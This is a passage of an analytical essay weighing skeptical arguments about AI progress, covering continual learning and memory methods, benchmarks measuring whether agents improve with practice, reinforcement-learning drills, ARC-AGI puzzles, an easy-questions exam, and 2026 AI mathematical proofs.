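- By 2032, AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. An AI video editor would understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would.

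The tax forecast mostly concerns long tasks on a computer. The 2032 forecast is the one that tests the claim about learning.

Patel's essay covers all four steps of the skeptical argument: jobs require learning, the models lack it, he saw no obvious way to add it to the current kind of model, and he expected a solution to take about seven years. His support for the seven-year estimate is thin. He points out that GPT-1 had only just appeared seven years earlier, which shows that a lot can happen in that time but not how long this problem will take to solve. In December 2025 he added an argument about the skills that labs drill into models before release.

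### Why deployed models stay fixed

Karpathy has compared language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he won't remember them. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database. Praise or correction in a chat does not change its weights.

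Developers could in principle keep training a model while people use it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many skills. Training on new material adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that material, and nothing in the procedure protects the old skills that depend on them. Developers avoid the problem by shuffling the training data so that examples of every skill keep turning up, but they can't shuffle experience on a job in advance because it arrives in sequence.

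The brain seems to handle this with two systems that work at different speeds. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex learns slowly. According to an influential theory, the hippocampus lets the neocortex absorb new memories gradually, mixed in with other experiences. This mixing has roughly the same effect as shuffling a neural network's training data. Language models have a slow system, their weights, and something like a fast one, their context window, but in normal use nothing passes from the window to the weights.

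Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Transformer says it is as inevitable in large language models as it was in the tiny networks of the 1980s, and mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by the researcher Andrew Lampinen, argues that scale and broad training have greatly reduced the problem. In larger networks, the adjustments for different tasks interfere less with each other. Apparent forgetting is also often superficial, since retraining only the last layers can bring the old skill back. Lampinen's best evidence is that labs already train each model in several very different stages, one after another, and no current model would work if every stage wiped out the one before.

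This is persuasive for supervised training, where engineers choose the data and test the result before anybody uses it. It applies less to a model that updates itself unattended on whatever a customer types. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Lampinen. He calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, although he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

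Even if the forgetting problem were solved, labs would have reasons to keep the weights fixed. Malicious users could teach a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing afterward.

### What stands in for learning

Since the weights stay fixed, developers have found other ways to carry experience forward, and most products combine several of them.

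The simplest way for a model to learn on the job is to keep everything in its context window. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples placed there, as GPT-3 first showed in 2020, and it keeps the full record, including details that nobody yet knows will matter. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, but that is only a small part of what a person takes in over a career. Each new word also takes more computation to produce as the window fills, and the model loses the window's contents when the session ends.

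Retrieval gets around the size limit by storing documents outside the model and fetching those that look relevant. The stored text stays exact indefinitely. However, the system has to search for the right thing, and only so many documents fit in the window at once. Retrieval also preserves only what somebody wrote down, which for most jobs is a small part of what an experienced worker knows.

An agent can also write its own memory files, such as a note that a certain kind of bug usually comes from a certain module. These notes can record a lesson instead of a transcript, and any copy of the model can read them. They leave out whatever the agent failed to notice or couldn't put into words. They also become outdated, and an agent may trust an old note over new evidence.

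Compaction keeps the gist of a session but loses reasons and details, as Patel found with his code. It can also help, evidently because a long record hurts the performance of some models. In tests on a board game, the research group Epoch AI varied how much text a model could accumulate before it had to summarize. With the tighter limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

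Periodic retraining is the only substitute in wide use that changes the weights. Developers collect new material, mix it with old material to limit forgetting, and release a new version. What the model learns becomes part of its general ability and takes up no room in the context window. But the process is slow and expensive, and it normally produces one model for everybody, so it isn't tailored to the preferences of a single podcaster. A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which take up about as much storage as a short phone video. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA.

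Updating weights during use comes closest to what Patel wants, but so far it is mostly research. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one, and the small network's weights change when the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning, presented in November 2025, arranges a network in fast and slow layers, somewhat like the brain's two systems. HOPE, the model built on it, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, while large commercial models are thought to have around a trillion. Google's tests also did not check whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such work probably makes a model "forget a little bit less". Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, instead trains a second network to turn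 a document into a LoRA update at once, without the usual training run.

In January 2026 Transformer reported a prediction by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during the year. The features that labs have put into wide use since then have improved, but none of them change the model's weights. Chat products keep written memories of their users, and coding agents summarize their sessions and save reusable instructions.

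### Do agents improve with practice?

Ordinary benchmarks can't answer this question because they start the model afresh on every problem. In 2025, researchers began building sequences of related tasks. LifelongAgentBench covers databases and operating systems, and SWE-Bench-CL puts software repairs from the same project in order. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several more and adds a sequence of machine-learning research tasks. A rising score on such a sequence doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning, since later tasks may be easier. A high total may only show that the model was good to begin with.

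Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with both problems by running each system twice. In one run it keeps whatever it has accumulated, and in the other the researchers wipe its memory before every task. The difference between the two is the gain from experience. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

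A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with its memory intact has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

One of the six task sequences gives an agent the role of a newly hired data engineer. It must answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers how the tables fit together needs fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so part of that knowledge becomes wrong.

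The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The table compares methods of keeping experience for the two models that the researchers tested with several methods.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with summaries | 23.9% | $38.6 |
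| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with summaries | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepads and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system Mem0 gained as much as plain context did. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, who leads the project, suggested a reason for the weak results: an agent may treat what it has written down as settled, which makes it harder to correct when circumstances change.

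Gains varied widely around the averages. Claude Code gained 65.1% at forecasting sales and 43.6% on the database. The top-ranked system gained little in poker, in work on a codebase, and in a set of epidemiological studies where misleading correlations hid the real pattern. Some failures look silly. In one sales run, the agent forecast too many bed frames, overcorrected and forecast too few, and then returned to its original number, even though earlier results had shown it was too high.

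These systems improve with experience even though their weights are fixed, but they miss most of the available improvement. The formula measures gains against the maximum possible score, so it is unclear how a person would compare. The models date from the first half of 2026.

In a more recent test, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure card-based wilderness board game ten times. They may take notes, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, scored out of 21 objectives. To separate learning from skill, Epoch AI also gives each model a run of only two playthroughs, both scored, and subtracts that result from the first. In July 2026 the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative, so eight rounds of practice had produced no measurable improvement. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one experimental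 setting, and other leading models two or three.

That is a big change for three months, though better models may not explain all of it. Over the same period, Epoch AI clarified the instructions and added a version in which several agents play at once. Two other findings temper the result. Extending the run from ten playthroughs to 18 made little difference, although people can need dozens to master the game. Outside auditors who reviewed the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI reasonably declined to force regular tidying, because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

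Thirteen people completed the same exercise, and one reached all 21 objectives. Since GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. But a high final score is not the same as fast learning. Astra's first results depended on a single card that let it skip much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because the test was meant to measure more than finding one trick.

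The largest test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), provides less evidence about learning than its name suggests. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise failed work once after feedback. The paper presents this as evidence of how hard sustained learning is. But an agent that neither learned nor forgot anything, and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level, would pass about 46% of levels and finish 24% of tasks. The grading is also strict, since a level has 27 requirements on average and missing one fails it. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but that gain combines learning with the benefit of another try. The paper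 acknowledges that measuring what agents retain from earlier tasks would require a matched run with memory wiped before each task, as in Asawa's design.

### Two replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel that continual learning is a distraction. If labs keep scaling their systems, he wrote, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Transformer quotes him alongside the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks language models would have a transformational impact even without continual learning. Lambert doesn't expect language models to learn as people do, any more than aircraft engineers set out to build a bird. He thinks the problem Patel describes is one of engineering, because almost nobody gives a model the information that an employee absorbs. Using GPT-5 Pro, he estimated that his entire blog came to about 500,000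 tokens, which would already fit in some context windows, but he had never tried loading it. He expected models to handle such material much better in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

The tests partly support Lambert's reply. Putting the whole history in the context window worked as well as any other method, and newer models made better use of their notes in the board game. His reply is weaker when the relevant experience was never written down. A blog archive shows what Lambert published, but not the drafts he rejected or why he rejected them. An assistant could record much of that from now on, but a model would still have to turn a large, messy record into good judgment. The sales forecasts suggest that models sometimes can't do this even with a small record.

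Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted most of Patel's essay. He agreed that learning on the job matters and gave a similar date for the tax milestone. They disagreed mainly about humanlike learning, which Kokotajlo gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date. He expected AI to become better than any human programmer around early 2028 and then to speed up AI research itself, so that inventions that would otherwise arrive in 2032 would arrive in 2028. *AI 2027* describes a gradual transition in which labs retrain their models on new material every week, then every day, with a growing share of it coming from real work. Eventually a more elegant method replaces this makeshift one.

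This reply disputes only the last step of the argument, that the wait will be long. It also holds only if AI can take over research without first learning on the job as researchers do. If research is the kind of work Patel describes, the speedup depends on AI already having the ability that the faster research is supposed to produce.

### Can a fixed network learn by taking notes?

Lambert's reply assumes that a good enough context can substitute for changing the weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, denies this in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Language models first learn by imitating human text. When people learn, their brains change over a long time, and a model trained to imitate them would have to reproduce the effect of those changes with weights that no longer change. Byrnes thinks this is impossible for any deep subject.

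Byrnes illustrates this claim with a thought experiment. He imagines a language model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked to go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A language model produces each word by passing its context through a fixed number of layers. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, as eigenvectors do on matrix multiplication, and he holds that there are more of these steps than the layers can get through. For the next word, the model starts again at the first layer with the same weights, so it understands the textbook no better than before. A human student has the same trouble on the first day, but after some weeks her brain has changed and she can understand the textbook.

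A commenter on the post objects that the model can write down what it has worked out. Its next pass then starts from a clearer explanation, and reinforcement learning can reward it for writing explanations it can easily use. Models that reason at length before answering already get past the limit on layers this way. Byrnes replies that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model couldn't follow the good explanations already in it.

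Nobody has run the experiment, and existing tests provide only limited evidence. A model that learns a database stores some prices in cents has learned a fact, which is easy to record in notes. The epidemiological studies required something closer to new understanding, and gains on them were near zero, as Byrnes would predict. But those studies are full of statistical traps that many people might miss too. Proofs of new theorems, such as the one on prime numbers that Astra contributed to, don't settle the question either, because they can rely entirely on concepts the model already had.

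Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to learning with fixed weights. He allows that a program which gathers new data and keeps retraining the model might work, though he says the learning would then come from the program, not from imitation. His argument therefore weakens Lambert's position much more than Kokotajlo's. The same commenter also doubts that automating AI research requires learning as deep as Byrnes describes. Statistics, machine learning and neighboring fields have well-developed concepts, which models have already learned in training, and much useful work can still be done with them. If so, the premise Kokotajlo needs is at least plausible.

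### What would refute the claim

Skeptics seldom say what result would change their minds. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, does. His paper models a job as a series of E decisions, of which the AI can't predict a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) from what it already knows. A person has to supply those, and also has to check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. If each of these costs grows in proportion to the number of decisions, then total human effort is

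H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where the three c terms stand for the cost per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Better AI makes the bracket smaller, but a job twice as large still takes twice as much human effort.

The result depends on Liang's stated assumption that the AI does not learn during the job. If it did, ν, the share of decisions needing a person, would fall as work went on. Liang says his framework would be false if ν were proportional to t^(−α) for some α above zero, where t is the number of decisions made so far. In a job of 1,000 decisions, a constant ν of 0.3 means that a person must step in 300 times. If ν starts at 1 and falls as 1/√t, the total is about 62, and if it falls as 1/t, the total is between seven and eight. In March 2026 Liang wrote that no current system demonstrated such a decline in ν and that it would take a breakthrough in design.

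The condition is useful but incomplete, because learning of this kind would shrink only the first term in the bracket. If a person still had to check a fixed share of the output, total effort would still rise in proportion to the size of the job. To remove the bottleneck, the AI would also have to earn enough trust that people checked less and less of its output, as they do with a good employee.

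The database test comes close to measuring what Liang asks for. According to Asawa's talk in August, agents make noticeably fewer exploratory queries by the tenth question than at the start, even when they have only their context to rely on. The agents are querying a database rather than a person, so strictly speaking the result doesn't count against Liang. But it does show effort per decision falling within a single job without any change to the system's weights, which makes it less obvious that a breakthrough is necessary. A power law would require the improvement to continue, however, and in the board game it leveled off after about ten rounds.

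### How far the gap has narrowed

Patel's complaint that users are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box" was fair in June 2025 but is now too strong. Several systems measurably improve with practice, and in the board game the gain from practice rose from nothing to a quarter of the available objectives between July and October 2026. The new models used the same basic memory methods as the old ones, notes and summaries. This is evidence against the third step of the argument, that incremental progress won't supply the missing ability, at least for knowledge that fits on a page.

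No one has yet measured the gap that Patel cared about most. His test is an editor after six months on the job, but the sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* run to a few dozen tasks, or 90 at most. Human workers do hundreds or thousands of tasks and keep what they learned at the beginning. Asawa also says that learning an individual's preferences is very difficult to evaluate, so the podcast work that started the argument is among the least tested.

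It is also uncertain how much complex work needs continual learning. Lampinen considers it one of the widest gaps between people and AI, but says it isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a new field of mathematics inefficiently may still find something new in it. The need is hard to deny for jobs like editing Patel's podcast, where most of the value lies in knowing one employer well. Asawa believes the lasting solution will involve changing the model's weights, and would even restart training from scratch to get it, but he expects another year or two of easy gains from methods that don't change them.

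## The claim that AI follows manuals and drilled routines

Some skeptics compare AI to a worker who can follow any manual but is lost without one. They say a model does well when somebody has written the procedure down or its developers have trained it repeatedly on the task, and badly when a person would improvise or use know-how that nobody recorded. This complaint is about how a model handles something new the first time, whereas the complaint about learning on the job is about what it retains from experience.

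*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an especially strong version of the claim. It argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from very little new data, and that no stock of slowly learned skills can replace it, however large. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first copied a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top league. A professional player who practiced 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice. People therefore learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

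The ratio is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because AlphaStar knew nothing except StarCraft, while a language model comes to a new task with a great deal of general knowledge. But the post also argues that, although language models had read nearly everything and produced trillions of words, there was not one example of a correct and novel idea from them in any academic field. It put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

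### How developers drill a skill

Suppose a lab wants its model to build financial forecasts in Excel. Developers make a practice environment with a copy of the program that the model can operate, a large set of tasks, and a checker for each task that tests whether the finished spreadsheet is right. The model then attempts each task several times. Its attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. The checker scores every attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the developers use these scores to adjust the model's weights.

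In a common version of this method, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same task:

adjustment for attempt i ∝ (rᵢ − r̄) × (the change in weights that makes attempt i more probable)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The two successes get a factor of +0.75, which makes them more probable, and the six failures get −0.25, which makes them less probable. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can do only sometimes.

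The checker also doesn't show which steps of an attempt helped. A successful run of 200 steps may contain 50 useless ones, and training reinforces those too. The useful steps stand out only over many tasks, because they turn up more often in successes than in failures. A model needs much more practice than a person partly because a person who gets a spreadsheet wrong can usually find the bad cell, understand the mistake, and avoid it from then on.

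### Why drill a fast learner?

Patel made a second argument about this practice in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He was puzzled that many people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about this kind of training. He argued that building skills into models beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might need before they start work.

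Patel tells of a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought this reply overlooked what makes human workers valuable. He argues that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for that lab's next small task. A job includes hundreds of these tasks, and they change from day to day.

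Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current training to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which engineers wrote down the rules that human specialists followed. Labs now pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers for models to imitate. Millidge took the need for this effort as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn, and became slightly more skeptical that AGI would arrive soon.

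Patel considers two replies. One, similar to Kokotajlo's, is that labs are drilling models to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could do that. He adds that labs also teach models to make PowerPoint slides, which automating research doesn't require, so they must expect their models to keep learning poorly on the job. This last inference is weak, because a company that expected a fast learner in 2028 would still want to sell a 2026 model that makes good slides.

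The other reply is that drilling is efficient. Even for a fast learner, teaching a skill once and copying it to every user takes less training than having each copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says it can't work for skills that matter at only one company. That limit is fair, but it leaves him with a much narrower argument. Practice environments for Excel no longer show much about how well models learn, so the evidence has to come from what models do where nobody has built an environment.

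Machine learning educator Andrew Ng describes the same process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. The first language models became general by training on the public web, which covers almost everything. Once labs had used up most of the open web, progress became more piecemeal. To improve a model in one niche of healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate text about it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a browser, they build many "RL gyms", simulated environments in which it practices a narrow set of tasks. A typical person can handle a far wider range of tasks after much less reading and practice.

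Ng still expects piecemeal improvement to keep driving rapid progress, and he thinks models' ability to generalize, though limited, will help. But he rejects the idea that language models will lead to AGI within a few years. His account supports the claim that current models lack a humanlike way of learning, but it leaves open how far they can get without one.

### Could enough drills produce a general skill?

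A reader's comment under Patel's essay gives the best reply to both of them. Training on text also began as a drill, since the model only practiced predicting the next word. But the text was so varied that the model developed a broad understanding of the world, which it could apply to questions nobody had asked. The commenter suggests that practice in a wide enough range of environments may do the same for action. The model would learn skills that apply across Excel, a browser and a warehouse system, such as how to explore an unfamiliar tool, notice that something has gone wrong and keep useful notes, instead of learning each system separately. It could then work things out in a new situation.

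The commenter's second suggestion works even if each model remains a slow learner. A large group of AI agents could notice from customers' complaints that it was bad at something, build practice environments for that skill, and retrain itself. It might need a thousand times more data than a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it could still learn a new job sooner. The commenter names winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars. The same would apply to running a central bank or negotiating a merger, where there are few chances to practice.

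Whether drills add up in this way is hard for outsiders to test. Labs don't publish a list of what they have trained on, so a model's success at a task may come from general skill or from practice at something nearly identical. A good test needs tasks designed to be new to the model.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

François Chollet proposed such a test in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can buy any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula is

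intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

The top of the fraction grows with how much a task differs from anything the system has encountered, and the bottom grows with how much knowledge its designers built in and how much it has practiced. AlphaStar would score poorly because of its 60,000 years of experience, even though it beats nearly all StarCraft players.

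Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples and apply to a new grid. The only prior knowledge needed is what small children have, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. In one puzzle, the examples show three-by-three grids turning into nine-by-nine grids, and the solver must produce the large grid that matches the small one below, in which # is a colored square and a dot is an empty one.

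```
Given:     Answer:

# . #      # . #   . . .   # . #
# . #      # . #   . . .   # . #
# # .      # # .   . . .   # # .

           # . #   . . .   # . #
           # . #   . . .   # . #
           # # .   . . .   # # .

           # . #   # . #   . . .
           # . #   # . #   . . .
           # # .   # # .   . . .
```

The rule is to replace each colored square in the small grid with a copy of the whole small grid, and each empty square with an empty block. The top row of the small grid is colored, empty, colored, so the top of the large grid is a copy, an empty block, and another copy. Most people see this within a minute, but knowing it doesn't help with the next puzzle, which may be about gravity or filling in holes.

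ARC Prize has replaced the test twice as AI caught up.

| Version | Human results | Early AI results | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 77% for the average online worker, 98% for science and engineering graduates | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 87.5% for a preview of o3 in December 2024, at about $4,500 a puzzle; 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, at $11.64 |
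| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 60% for the average test-taker; at least two people solved every puzzle; about $17 a puzzle | About 4% or less | 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, at $15.72; 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, at $13.62 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can finish every game; the baseline is the median number of actions | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, depending on the harness; 100% for GPT-6.2 by mid-November |

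AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI, less than one year on the second, and about six months on the third. The price of a good score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of almost 400 in a single year, and a good score on ARC-AGI-2 now costs less than ARC Prize paid people to take the test.

A skeptic can answer that labs drilled their models on puzzles of this kind, and there is evidence of that for the first two versions. OpenAI trained the preview of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize later noticed that Gemini 3 used the test's standard color code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The test puzzles still had different rules from the practice ones, so the models had to generalize to some extent, but not as far as Chollet intended.

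Astra's efficiency at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain as a drilled routine. If a lab trained Astra on thousands of generated practice games, and that practice taught it to explore new ones in fewer actions than people need, then drilling produced a general skill, as the reader of Patel's essay suggested it might.

Astra's intelligence under Chollet's definition depends on what counts as experience. Astra needed less experience within a game than people do, but if all its training counts, it remains far behind them. Employers have little reason to care about that training, because the developer pays for it once and they see only how quickly the model adapts afterward. Experience within the game is the more useful measure for predicting what AI can do at work, though most offices are much less orderly than games with fixed rules.

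### Failing at easy questions

Melanie Mitchell's point about the bar exam, that a machine's score is weak evidence about its other abilities, also applies to much easier questions. In *Jagged Intelligence*, her Yale Review essay on the uneven abilities of AI, she gives the example of Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis are still kiwis. Models often subtracted the five. In the word problems they had learned from, every number was needed for the answer. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details.

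We would expect this from a system that follows a drilled routine. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A year later, this may no longer be true of the best models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one model then available got wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family tests one skill with different names, wording or layout.

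Each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated ordinary accuracy on a single try and a much stricter score. Under the stricter score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16.

| Model | Correct on one try | Families passed under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
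| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models average 85.8% under the strict rule. Part of the drop occurs because errors compound, as they do on long tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, 97.8% accuracy would let it pass only about 70% of families. It passes 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. It gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it gets almost no questions right only some of the time. It misses a small number of questions every time, usually while answering the other three in the family correctly. Weaker models more often get the same question right on some tries and wrong on others.

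Three correct answers and one wrong one look like the brittleness Mitchell describes. Models from different companies also tend to get the same question wrong. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. This suggests that something about that version is hard for language models in general, though people who checked it found nothing odd.

The best models, however, now fail mostly because they misread images, which doesn't fit the idea of a drilled routine very well. Kelly and colleagues had another AI sort the wrong answers by cause, and 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The kiwi mistake, in which a model answers the familiar version of a question, now accounts for only 8%. An example is giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition has changed. On families that involve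 mathematics or following a procedure, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 98.3% even under the strict rule. Extra reasoning hardly reduces the visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasons at length instead of briefly, its strict score rises from 55% to 97.5% on the mathematical families but only from 67% to 70% on the visual ones.

It is also unclear whether people would do better by the same standard, since nobody asked a person to answer 16 questions in a row without a mistake. When four people each tried the first question in every family, they got 90.8% right, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of the four missed. The selection also lowered the models' scores, since every question had to be one that an earlier model got wrong. The results are therefore not a fair comparison of people and AI. The exam's best support for Mitchell is its evidence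 that how hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models had the most trouble with tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects.

### Proofs for which there was no manual

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the claim because nobody has written down how to solve them. AI solved many of them in 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the run began in May, when an OpenAI language model settled the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI followed with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On October 6, it released hundreds of results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician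 at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables the minus signs let terms cancel, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in roughly n³ steps. The permanent has no such shortcut, and the best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps. For n = 50, the determinant takes about a hundred thousand steps and the permanent about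 a quadrillion.

Mathematicians believed that no method could compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, meaning n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, but they could not prove it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI's has the power 5/4 instead of 4/3. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), so both bounds eventually exceed it because they raise log n to a power above 1. The difference between the bounds suggests that neither company just repeated the other's argument.

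These results refute the strong form of the claim, that AI can only carry out procedures from its training data. Such a system could not have settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The results also answer the Effective Altruism Forum post, at least if a correct and novel *result* is enough. But the post's standard was a novel *idea*, which is harder to establish. A proof might introduce a new concept, but it might also combine known techniques in a way nobody had tried, or work through more cases than a person would have patience for.

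### How new were the results?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender helped popularize the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (September 2026), Gebru and Bender argued that companies had oversold the summer's achievements, and that experts who examined the mathematical ones found them less novel than they had looked.

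The fluid equations give this objection its best support. Wright (2026) reports in *Mathematics Just Got Its First Taste of the AI Job-Pocalypse* that many mathematicians accused OpenAI of steamrolling Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been about to publish on a related problem. In a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge extended a program by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa "with a great deal of help from LLMs", and he credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this possible. theHigherGeometer complains that OpenAI's proof did not properly cite the recent work that the whole approach relied on. If the proof did rely on that work, people supplied the key insight and the model carried it through, which is still remarkable but closer to what skeptics say AI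 can do.

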